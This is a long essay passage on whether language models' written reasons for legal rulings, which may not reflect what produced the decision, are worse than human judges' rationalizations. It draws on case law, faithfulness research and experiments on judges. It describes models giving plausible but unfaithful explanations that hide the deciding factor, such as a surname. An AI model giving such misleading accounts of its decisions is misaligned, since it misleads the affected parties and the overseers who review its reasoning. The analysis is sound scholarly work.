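# Are machine-written judicial reasons any worse than human rationalizations?

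## What judicial reasons are for, and how they can differ from what moved the judge

A judge who decides a dispute usually makes an order, which fixes what the parties must do, and gives reasons for it. For about a century, critics have said that the reasons come after the decision and do not report what produced it. Researchers now say much the same of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which some courts already use for parts of their work. Such a model can take in the papers of a case and return a decision with a page of fluent reasons that may have little to do with how it reached that decision. Some writers make the parity argument, that if human judicial opinions are rationalizations too, then a machine whose written reasons fail to report its workings has no defect that human judges lack. To assess this argument, we need to know what courts want reasons for and to separate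 several things that people may mean by "the judge's reasons".

### The duty to give reasons

In common law countries, a reasoned judgment typically sets out the facts, summarizes the evidence, identifies the issues that decide the case, explains how the judge resolved them, and ends with the order. Its main readers are the parties, their lawyers and any court that hears an appeal.

*Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, decided by the Court of Appeal in February 1999, is the English case that states most plainly what judicial reasons are meant to secure. O'Hanlon (1999) gives the facts in *Friday Law Report*. The plaintiffs bought a flat after a surveyor reported no apparent hazard from ground movement. When they tried to sell, a different surveyor from the same firm found structural movement, the buyer withdrew, and the plaintiffs sued the firm for negligence. The central issue at trial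 was whether the flat already had subsidence at the time of the original survey. Each side called an expert valuer and an expert engineer. The judge said he preferred the defendants' experts but, in a 29-page judgment, did not say why. The evidence left that conclusion open to him, as the case note *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000) records, but the Court of Appeal still set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial.

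Lord Justice Henry gave two grounds for the duty to give reasons. Fairness requires that the parties, especially the loser, know why they won or lost, because a loser without reasons cannot tell whether the judge made a mistake that an appeal could correct. Having to give reasons also "concentrates the mind", so the decision is more likely to rest soundly on the evidence. The fairness ground concerns what people can do with the reasons after the decision, whereas under the second ground, expecting to write reasons is supposed to change the decision itself. If a judge made up her mind before thinking about reasons, and nothing she found while writing could change it, that second benefit would disappear, but the loser might still get something useful for an appeal.

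How much a judge must write depends on the dispute. If the only question is which witness is telling the truth, it may be enough to state which one the judge believed. If experts have exchanged arguments, she must address those arguments and explain her preference. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a judge need not explain every factor that weighed with her, but must record the matters that were critical to her decision. *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2026), a barrister's collection of the main passages on the subject, describes the case as still the leading authority. The right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also normally requires a reasoned judgment, but not a detailed answer to every argument.

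The courts speak throughout of "why" the judge reached the decision, as though that were a single thing. Some of what they allow is hard to reconcile with reading "why" as only a record of what moved the judge. Lord Justice Henry said that a judge accused of omitting reasons should have the chance to supply them by affidavit after judgment. Under *English*, an appeal court that finds the reasons unclear should search the underlying materials for reasons that cogently justify the decision, a principle the High Court repeated in January 2026. The affidavit may be an accurate recollection or a reconstruction, and a reason found in those materials can support the result without anyone having shown that it was the trial judge's reason.

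Lawyers who write about government agencies add further purposes for giving reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), mention outside scrutiny, the detection of bias and public cooperation. They also mention respect, because an authority that gives no reasons treats the person before it as an object to manage rather than as someone who can think about what is happening to her. The point about respect seems to apply at least as strongly to courts.

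### One eviction, several reasons

Suppose a statute requires a landlord to give sixty days' notice before an eviction, and a landlord gives fifty-five. The tenant has just lost her job and has two children at the local school. The judge sets the eviction aside and writes a short judgment that cites the defective notice. But she decided the case out of sympathy for the tenant. If a tenant she disliked had received the same notice, she would have called the five-day shortfall trivial and let the eviction stand.

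The defective notice is her *stated reason*, the ground that the published decision gives for its outcome. It is also a *justifying reason*, a consideration that supports the outcome in law, regardless of who thought of it or when. It would support the outcome even if nobody in the courtroom had noticed the missing days. The *operative grounds* are the factors that actually produced the outcome, whether or not the judge knows them, and here they include sympathy.

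The story so far leaves open the judge's *motivating reasons*, the considerations she took herself to be acting on. She may have known that she was rescuing a family and looked for a legal ground for doing so. Then the family's hardship was her motivating reason, and the judgment conceals it. Or she may have sincerely believed that she was applying the notice rule as she would to anyone. Then the defect was her motivating reason, and the judgment is honest but still wrong about what produced the result. A reader of the judgment could not tell which had happened, because the words, the order and the law are the same in both cases.

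Suppose instead that sympathy made the judge read the notice with unusual care, but that she would have upheld the eviction, with regret, if she had found that it gave sixty days. Then both the defect and her sympathy moved her to decide as she did, and her judgment is true but incomplete. It is unclear whether *English* permits her to omit the sympathy. Read literally, the duty to record whatever was critical to the decision would cover it, but the court was evidently thinking of the issues that the parties had argued.

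Philosophers commonly distinguish justifying reasons from motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls justifying reasons "normative" and describes them as reasons that favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guide her. A person can have motivating reasons without any justifying ones, as in the encyclopedia's example of Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires explain what he does but justify none of it. The difference is harder to notice in the eviction case because a good justification does exist, and it appears where a reader expects the explanation. Operative grounds are a wider category than either kind of reason, since they also include factors such as a judge's tiredness or a tenant's accent, which can help to produce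 a decision without being anyone's reason for it.

### The realist charge

The classic statement of the claim that judges decide first and find reasons afterwards comes from the American legal realists, a loose group of lawyers who set out in the 1920s and 1930s to describe how courts actually behave. Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge with eleven years on the bench, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* that in difficult cases he brooded over all the material and waited for a hunch. He distinguished the judgment itself from the judge's "rationalization" of it, and thought that the official kind of reasoning appeared only in the opinion. In one patent case he got his hunch, ruled for the patent holder, and then "so bewordled my opinion in support of my hunch" that both sides accepted the result. Jerome Frank's *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) made this a general thesis. Frank argued that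 people, including judges, ordinarily begin with a conclusion and then look for premises to support it, so judicial opinions contain nothing resembling the actual process of judging. His best illustration concerns drunken drivers who injured someone. Courts in Georgia held that recklessness could amount to "assault with intent to kill", and courts in Iowa held that it could not. Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was mild and Iowa's was stiff, so the two readings allowed roughly the same punishment, and Frank inferred that the courts had started from the punishment rather than from the meaning of intent. A judge's recollections, an analogy with everyday thinking and an inference from sentencing law are suggestive evidence at best, and experiments on judges came only much later.

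Hutcheson and Frank both accepted that the law affects how judges decide. Hutcheson approved of the hunch, but he relied on it only in hard cases, after canvassing the materials, and decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. Frank accepted that someone who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will normally drop it and try another, and that legal rules both suggest hunches to a judge and help her check them. Here, *rationalization* means reasons composed after a decision to support it, which do not describe what produced it. On Frank's account, the search for such reasons may still stop a judge from issuing some decisions.

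### How a language model produces a decision and its reasons

A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces all of the model's output, including both the decision and the reasons.

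Suppose someone gives the eviction papers to such a model and asks for a ruling followed by reasons. The model completes the computation that selects the words "set aside" before it writes any of the reasons. It then produces the reasons as a likely continuation of a text that already contains the papers and the outcome. The model has learned from a great deal of lawyers' writing, and lawyers explain such outcomes by discussing defective notices, so a paragraph about the notice is a likely continuation whatever tipped the ruling. The reasons could still accurately report what tipped it, because the later computation can draw on intermediate results of the earlier one, but nothing in the procedure requires them to.

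Many systems now produce intermediate text, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks more promising, since the text is part of the input from which the network computes its decision and can therefore influence it. But the case papers are also part of the input, so the tenant's circumstances may affect the ruling directly, without going through the chain of thought. The network may also settle the outcome internally before most of the text appears. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, takes experiments on this question to show that a model may or may not use such text to produce its answer, so each case has to be tested.

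The parties would usually read a final explanation that the model generates after its chain of thought. This explanation may summarize the chain of thought well, omit parts of it, or replace it with something more presentable. If the chain of thought doesn't accurately reflect the model's computation, even a perfect summary of it won't either.

A large model performs billions of arithmetical operations for each token, so no paragraph of English could transcribe that computation. A reasonable person would ask instead for a true account of which facts in the papers made the difference. Of the terms used in the eviction case, stated reasons, justifying reasons and operative grounds all make sense for a model. Motivating reasons may not, because they require a decider who takes herself to be acting on some consideration, and it is disputed whether a model does this.

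### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how closely stated reasons match the grounds that produced the decision, and *plausibility* is how convincing those reasons seem to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating the two. One of their examples is a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to describe how the program reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since an unconvincing one would at least make the judge cautious.

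The fact that people find an explanation useful also doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Human readers cannot grade faithfulness either, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They grade plausibility instead. An appeal court reviewing a human judgment is in much the same position. It can tell whether the reasons are clear and legally sound, which is most of what *English* requires, but it cannot tell from the text whether sympathy moved the judge.

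Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful loses information, so every method would fail a strict standard, and it is more sensible to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) applies this idea in a way that suits legal cases. It defines faithfulness by the difference between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that truly were. To estimate which concepts were truly influential, Matton uses a second model to rewrite the input so that a chosen concept changes, and then estimates statistically how much each concept affects the answers. In the eviction case, this would mean giving the tenant a large salary and a second home, keeping the notice five days short, and seeing whether the ruling changes.

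In research on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, "faithfulness" often has a different meaning, which is agreement between the output and the material the user supplied. A machine-written judgment could be faithful in this sense, quoting every date in the file correctly, and still leave out whatever decided the case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers mix up the two senses. A plausible judgment can also be legally unsound, for example because it rests on a repealed statute.

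These training and measurement problems persist because plausibility is easy to observe and faithfulness is not. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models pushes them towards convincing explanations, and that most evaluations of those explanations have also focused on plausibility. Researchers who try to measure faithfulness have to rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Any figure for how faithful a model's reasons are therefore depends partly on the test used.

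## The parity argument, premise by premise

The parity argument begins with a claim about judges and ends with a conclusion about machines. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. Judges' stated reasons often do not report what produced the decision.
2. Such reasons still do what we require of judicial reasons.
3. A model's stated reasons depart from its decision process in the same way and no further.
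4. Human reasons have nothing else of value that the machine's reasons lack.

The conclusion is that a model whose stated reasons are unfaithful has no extra defect.

In the eviction case, the judge acted out of sympathy and cited the defective notice. Premise 1 is that judges often do something like this. Premise 2 is that her judgment served its purpose anyway, since the landlord learned the legal ground and could appeal against it. Now suppose that a language model reads the same papers, that the mention of two children changes its ruling, and that it writes the same paragraph about the notice. Premise 3 is that this paragraph describes the model's computation at least as accurately as the judge's paragraph described her thinking. The argument needs premise 4 because the judge's reasons might have some other merit that makes up for their inaccuracy, in which case two equally inaccurate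 judgments may not be equally good. For instance, she may have to decide the next notice case, and the landlord's lawyer can hold her to what she wrote.

Premises 1 and 3 are factual claims, but their wording is imprecise. A model could go "further" than judges by being unfaithful more often, by leaving out weightier factors, or by leaving out kinds of factors that would never sway a judge. The word "often" in premise 1 also allows that many judgments do report what moved the judge. If a model's reasons almost never reported what moved the model, the comparison would fail even if its worst judgments were no worse than the worst human ones.

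### Writers who defend parity

None of the writers below states all four premises, and some of them would probably reject one or two.

Some legal theorists argue that the human mind is more opaque than an algorithm. They imagine an algorithm that helps judges to sentence repeat offenders by searching a database too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Its designers know that it looks for patterns, but not which pattern led to a particular sentence. With a human judge, these theorists say, we don't know which pattern she followed either, and we have only a rough idea of how minds find patterns at all. We overlook this because we habitually explain people's behaviour through beliefs and desires, which makes their decisions look transparent. Algorithms don't fit this habit, so we mistake their strangeness for a special kind of opacity.

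Whether the human mind is harder to understand than the network depends on what one wants to know. A general account of how a network learns is little help to a landlord who asks why he lost, since the same account applies to every ruling the network makes. He wants to know which facts decided his case, and according to the theorists themselves, the network's designers don't know that either.

The same theorists read cognitive science as showing that people make most decisions unconsciously and use argument mainly to defend them afterwards, whereas lawyers picture judicial reasoning as a series of logical steps that ends in a decision. Anyone who thinks a decision's justification depends on how the decider reached it would have to call the algorithm's decisions unjustified, and presumably most human ones too. The theorists would rather drop that requirement and count a decision as justified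 if someone can defend it after the fact. They sketch a system in which one module decides and another searches for a defence. They ask for no more explanation from a machine than from a person, at least where the machine performs no worse.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make the best-known case against a double standard. One of their targets was a House of Lords committee, which had declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They reply that human decision-makers can't give one. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until she finds some support, and her stated reasons may hide the true ones even when she knows what those are. Appeals reveal less than people suppose,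 because appellate courts are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's discretion or her view of a witness's credibility, and a party often needs permission to appeal.

Zerilli and colleagues take a more realistic standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said we can explain what something does by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the intentional stance. Someone who asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday wants to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, not a list of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues think that judges give this kind of explanation and that machines should give something similar. One example they borrow is an insurance program that tells a driver she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

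The statement in that example is useful only if it is true. A driver who gives up night driving and still pays the higher rate has good grounds for complaint. Zerilli and colleagues therefore defend parity in how *deep* an explanation must go, but their argument does not excuse a machine that names the wrong factors.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025) comes much closer to excusing it. The paper defends the "universal inscrutability argument", which holds that because nobody knows in mechanistic detail how either a brain or a language model reaches a legal decision, a machine's decision needs no explanation beyond what the law already demands of officials. Sarid and Ben-Zvi had objected that the relevant reasons in administrative law are those the official actually considered. Slosser and Olsen answer that "What matters is the quality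 of the justificatory reasons, and only that." They argue that an official's motivation may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision, and that the relevant reasons are the institution's, not the individual's.

They favour judging that quality by comparing it with human work. *What's in the Box?* (2021), an earlier chapter by Olsen and others, introduces an "administrative Turing test", which permits an algorithm's decisions only when a human cannot immediately tell them from human ones. The chapter's main example is a parent in Denmark who claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses because the illness is not serious enough under the statute, the parent needs to know the legal ground and the facts that counted against her. A description of the caseworker's neurons would not help her, and the chapter concludes that a description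 of an algorithm's mathematics would not either.

Such a test could expose a decision that misread the statute. But if an algorithm refused the claim because of the parent's surname and then cited the diagnosis, the test would find nothing wrong, because a caseworker who had relied on the diagnosis might write the same text. The test measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness. *What's in the Box?* also notes that Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful and to set out correctly the grounds that support the decision. The surname decision may comply if "support" means "justify in law", but it clearly doesn't if "support" means "produce". The chapter also keeps the agency fully responsible for every decision, however it was reached, so its case for parity is compatible with the view that responsibility matters. A defender of machines that replace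 judges outright would need a further argument for premise 4.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq puts less weight on reasons. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision, found each inadequate, and proposed a right to better decisions from humans or machines. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that by "better" Huq means well calibrated and attentive to matters such as due process and privacy. In statistics, an instrument is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about three in ten of the people it gives a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's own essay, Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, adds that every kind of decision-maker makes errors and that individual appeals can increase them. If mostly wealthy parents contest their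 children's deservedly low grades, flawed human reviewers may replace correct grades with wrong ones.

A court can compare a bail prediction with what the defendant later does, but no later event will show whether fifty-five days' notice should have been enough in the eviction case. For such questions, it is hard to say which decision is better without looking at the legal argument for it. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to arguments that start from how badly humans decide, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

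### Three versions of the argument

These writers tend to conflate three claims that need different support. The first is that human and machine judges are both opaque, meaning that nobody can see how either reached a decision. The second is that both rationalize. The third is that a reason's origin has no bearing on whether it justifies the outcome.

Opacity does not imply rationalization. Suppose the judge set the eviction aside because of the notice and would have done so for any tenant. Her stated reasons are then faithful, even though her neurons are hidden. Transparency does not prevent rationalization either. A program could score tenants on a short published points table and then attach a paragraph about notice periods that had nothing to do with the score.

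A defender who relies only on opacity can therefore use weaker factual premises. She can replace premise 1 with the claim that we usually cannot check whether a judge's reasons report what moved the judge, and premise 3 with the claim that we can check a model's reasons at least as well. These premises support only the weaker conclusion that our inability to see inside a model is no special objection to it. If someone shows that a particular model's reasons leave out what decided the case, her argument does not defend that model.

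The claim that judges and models both rationalize needs all four premises as they stand. It is also the version of the argument that evidence could most easily undermine, since experiments could show that judges' stated reasons are more faithful than the realists supposed, or that models' stated reasons are less faithful than judges'.

If the origin of reasons is irrelevant, the argument doesn't need premises 1 and 3. A sound legal justification from a machine would be sound even if every judge reported her operative grounds perfectly. The argument then depends on premises 2 and 4, and premise 2 has to be read strongly, as saying that we require only that judicial reasons justify the outcome. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a parity argument, because its conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with judges. The comparison serves to persuade, by suggesting that if courts have always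 accepted reasons without asking where they came from, their origin may never have mattered. Slosser and Olsen hold this view, but they approach it through the inscrutability of brains, which makes their position look more dependent on neuroscience than it is.

| Version | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are opaque | Weaker form: we usually cannot check judges' reasons | Needed | Weaker form: we are no worse placed to check a model's | Needed |
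| Both rationalize | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Origin is irrelevant | Not needed | Needed in a strong form | Not needed | Needed |

### Excusing both or condemning both

If judges and models turn out to be equally unfaithful in the reasons they give, that alone doesn't settle whether to excuse the machine or blame the judge. A landlord who learned that he had lost his case because the judge sympathized with the tenant would hardly be reassured to hear that machines do the same thing. He might conclude that both kinds of judgment are defective and that courts should try harder to find out why their judges rule as they do. Only premise 2 blocks this conclusion, so its defenders need a better reason to believe it than that courts have long tolerated rationalization.

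Courts may have tolerated rationalization without approving of it. Until recently only people could write judgments, and a legal system that insisted on verified reasons would have had no judges. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) mention but do not develop another possible explanation, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency and machines do not. Either explanation would make rationalization a fault that we tolerate in judges because removing it would require too great a sacrifice. We could still object to the same fault in a machine if removing it there required less sacrifice.

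Machine-written reasons could be no worse than human ones and still be unacceptable. If the parity argument succeeds, it shows that unfaithfulness gives us no more reason to reject a machine judge than a human one. It doesn't show how serious the shared defect is or answer other objections, such as that the machine gets the law wrong.

### Must one standard apply to both?

Zerilli and colleagues hold that the transparency required of a decision should depend on its stakes, not on who or what makes it. Parole decisions need regular performance reviews whether a person or a machine makes them, while a certificate of competence may be enough for a program that recommends films. They allow one exception, which is that regulators could probably hold machines to a higher standard if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little reason to adopt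 machines that were no better.

They also answer possible grounds for being stricter with machines. One is that a single algorithm can rule over millions. They reply that a supreme court's decisions also bind a whole country, and that greater impact should raise the standard for any decider. They answer the objection that nobody can dismiss or disgrace an algorithm by saying that we threaten people with such penalties because human motives lead them astray, and a machine has no such motives to correct. This reply treats accountability only as an incentive. A losing party may also want somebody who has to defend the decision and put it right, and a machine's lack of bad motives doesn't provide that.

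The remaining ground is that human institutions make people justify themselves to one another, as members of a committee do. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good justifications. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people at a photocopier were more willing to let someone jump the queue if she gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". They acknowledge that a queue is not a public committee. The finding also counts against their own side, because if people accept reasons with no content, litigants' acceptance of judges' reasons is poor evidence that those reasons serve their purpose, as premise 2 requires.

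In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter, because what is hidden may differ. If someone swings a bat at a person's eyes, she ducks. Scientists can't fully explain how her brain does this, but the process is stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. Human decision processes evolved slowly and in similar environments, while AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is a machine that follows its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would do, however obscure her thinking. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, he adds, but a machine may be racist in new ways, and plausible reasons composed afterwards will help to hide them.

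Hill denies that this is a double standard. He argues that if new kinds of humans appeared who changed as quickly as AI and might be as indifferent to human concerns, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either. He judges humans and AI alike by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and thinks humans currently do better.

His objection shows that premise 3 needs more than equal rates of unfaithfulness. A judge and a model might leave out the deciding factor equally often, and the landlord could still be better off with the judge because his lawyer has some idea of what she may have left out. Lawyers know to worry about sympathy, tiredness or a tenant's accent, but they would not think to worry about something like the order in which the file lists the exhibits.

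Defenders of parity can reply that Hill doesn't measure how uniform judges' hidden processes are, and that a court could use one fixed version of a model for every case, which would be more uniform in at least that respect than a bench of different people. They can add that the paper-clip scenario has little bearing on a system that can only uphold evictions or set them aside. I think most readers would agree that their best answer is that if the danger lies beneath the stated reasons, we should audit the system by varying the facts and observing its rulings, because more candid prose would not make the hidden process safer. But a defender who gave this answer would be accepting a stricter check for machines, unless courts audited judges in the same way.

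Günther and Kasirzadeh identify two situations that call for a stricter standard. One arises when only the design explains what went wrong. Software on a Boeing 737 Max pushed down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610, and the crash killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system believed the plane was going up and decided to correct it. An investigator would learn much more from knowing that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had malfunctioned. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too, as when a neurological disorder makes a patient swear at strangers. However, nobody can yet say in general how the brain's wiring produces intentions, whereas engineers can often inspect an algorithm and change it. People also choose an algorithm's design, so they bear more responsibility for what it does than for what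 other people do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that, by default, we should make algorithms more transparent than people where this is feasible at a reasonable cost.

The other situation involves "proper black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can translate into recognizable reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that takes 1,200 features of an image and decides whether it shows a dog. One decisive quantity might be the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's, multiplied by a third value and the cube root of a fourth. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Another program might produce an approximate translation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful without understanding the original quantity.

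This problem is easier to overlook in a language model than in an image classifier, because a language model can produce a page of reasons in good legal English, while a classifier produces none. If nobody can verify that those reasons describe what the network computed, the system is still a black box.

One reply to Günther and Kasirzadeh is that design explanations and judgments have different readers. Regulators and engineers could receive full details of how a model was built, while the landlord received the sort of reasons a judge would give him. The stricter standard would then apply to those who build and buy the system, and the published reasons would need to be no more faithful than before. A defender can also point out that knowing a network's architecture is very different from knowing why it ruled against a particular landlord, so the extra transparency may not tell him what he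 wants to know. Günther and Kasirzadeh also allow that other considerations may override their default, for example if it would keep powerful but opaque systems out of fields where they could lead to a breakthrough.

These replies don't remove the difficulty for premise 2. What we require of reasons may depend partly on what we can reasonably get. If someone could easily discover which facts influenced a model's decision, the landlord would have a good case for wanting those facts included in its stated reasons, even though no one could have demanded the same of a judge.

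### Why human deciders seem easier to understand

If human and machine deciders really are on a par, we need to explain why so many people find the machine more obscure. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner suggest in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) that people have an illusion of understanding human deciders. Earlier research had shown that people overestimate how well they understand things such as mechanical devices, and that they become less confident when they have to explain in detail how those things work. Bonezzi and colleagues applied this method of asking for explanations to decisions.

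They ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each, on judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, assessing job applicants from video interviews, and diagnosing disease from MRI scans. Each participant considered either a human or an algorithm doing the task and rated their own understanding of the decision process from 1 to 7. Half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. The average ratings were as follows.

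| Task | Human, rated first | Algorithm, rated first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Before explaining anything, participants rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had to explain first, the difference was only 0.19. The difference also shrank in the other two tasks, though it was still 0.8 in the task about recruiters.

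Further experiments tested whether people feel they understand a human decider because they project their own thinking onto that person. In one, 400 participants read either that ordinary people judge a defendant's risk easily and well, or that they do it with difficulty and badly. They then rated their understanding before and after trying to explain the decision. Among those told the task was easy, ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 among those told it was difficult. The falls for the algorithm, 0.72 and 0.91, did not differ significantly. People's sense of how they would decide also correlated more strongly with their sense of understanding the judge (0.76) than the algorithm (0.48). In another experiment, participants who were first asked to describe how they differed from a radiologist showed a much smaller illusion of understanding her, with ratings falling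 by 0.36 points instead of 1.06.

This is good evidence that laypeople are overconfident about human deciders, and that projection is part of the reason. It gives some support to the theorists who thought that people look transparent to us because we habitually explain them by their beliefs and desires. Bonezzi and colleagues start from the assumption that judges and algorithms are equally hard to understand, and their experiments don't show that it's true. A barrister who has appeared before the same judge for ten years may know a good deal about what moves her, and an online participant's failure to explain how judges decide is no evidence that the barrister couldn't. The experiments also concerned people's understanding of a decision process, so they bear on opacity but not on whether anyone's stated reasons are faithful. The algorithms in them didn't write judgments, either. Readers might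 project their own thinking onto a language model that writes like a judge, and feel that they understood it too.

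## Evidence on human judges: what moved them and what they wrote

Premise 1, that judges' stated reasons often leave out what produced the decision, is hard to test on ordinary judgments. The judge in the eviction case decides it only once, so nobody can observe what she would have done with a tenant she disliked. Researchers therefore give many judges the same case file, change one detail at random, and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the detail was an operative ground for at least some of the judges, and researchers can check whether the judges' written reasons mention it. The *disclosure rate* is the share of influenced decisions whose stated reasons mention the influence. For human judges it can only be estimated for a group, because nobody can tell which individuals would have decided differently on the other version.

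### Two generals and one appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing it was murdering civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. The only legal question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that if it did, the general had to go free.

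Each judge read about one of two generals, according to the study's *Online Appendix* (2026), which reprints the case file and the judges' reasons. Some read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who chaired a nationalist party after the war and had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Others read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission and expressed deep regret at the bloodshed. Remorse may affect a sentence, but it is irrelevant to whether someone committed a crime.

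Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent in the file. One earlier decision of the same appeal court had mentioned specific direction as part of the definition of aiding and abetting, which helped the general. The other had rejected that requirement after a long discussion. A judge could lawfully depart from either, because the facts were different and the remarks were arguably dicta (remarks the earlier court had not needed to reach its result).

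Counting the decisions in the appendix gives these numbers of judges who upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent helping the general | Precedent against the general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (defiant) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

Vuković lost his appeal 87% of the time and Horvat 41%, a difference of about 45 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn calculate that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred experiments. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small difference in the table was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision by mistake, since they gave reasons for the opposite result. If these entries are corrected, Vuković lost 14 of 15 times and Horvat 9 of 17, which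 is still a gap of 40 points.

Spamann and Klöhn also asked law professors to predict the result, and the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. This counts against Hill's argument that human decision processes, though hidden, are at least familiar. Lawyers may know that sympathy can sway a judge, but these professors underestimated its influence relative to the law.

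### What the American judges wrote

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics and concentrated on the precedent and other arguments of law and policy. The appendix contains one marginal exception, a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and complained that he had done nothing to restrain the killers at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". This judge mentioned the remorse only to dismiss it. No judge wrote that Horvat's regret had helped him or that Vuković's contempt had hurt him, so the disclosure rate for the defendant's character was zero or nearly zero.

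By contrast, 20 of the 29 judges who gave reasons mentioned the precedent, and ten of those 20 followed it. All five judges who discussed the unfavourable precedent in Vuković's case followed it, while only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the suspicion that a judge's view of the defendant affected how binding the precedent seemed.

Two of the judges who freed Horvat set aside the question the parties had argued and acquitted him on the ground that his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. The defence had not raised this point and had described specific direction in its brief as the only issue in the appeal. No judge acquitted Vuković on this ground.

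What these judges wrote doesn't show whether they hid their real reasons. As in the eviction case, a judge may have wanted to free Horvat and looked for an argument to justify it, or she may have sincerely found the defence more persuasive because Horvat was a decent man.

### The same case in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, ran the experiment in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India, and combined the results with the American ones. The study, published in a journal as *Judges in the Lab* (2021), covers 299 judges. After the precedent had made no difference in the United States, the researchers added a much stronger one for the other six countries. The case file was based on a real appeal in which the tribunal had held that specific direction was necessary and had acquitted the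 general. The researchers changed the names in that decision and gave it to some of the judges as a precedent. Its facts matched the judges' case exactly, so a judge who followed precedent at all had to reverse the conviction.

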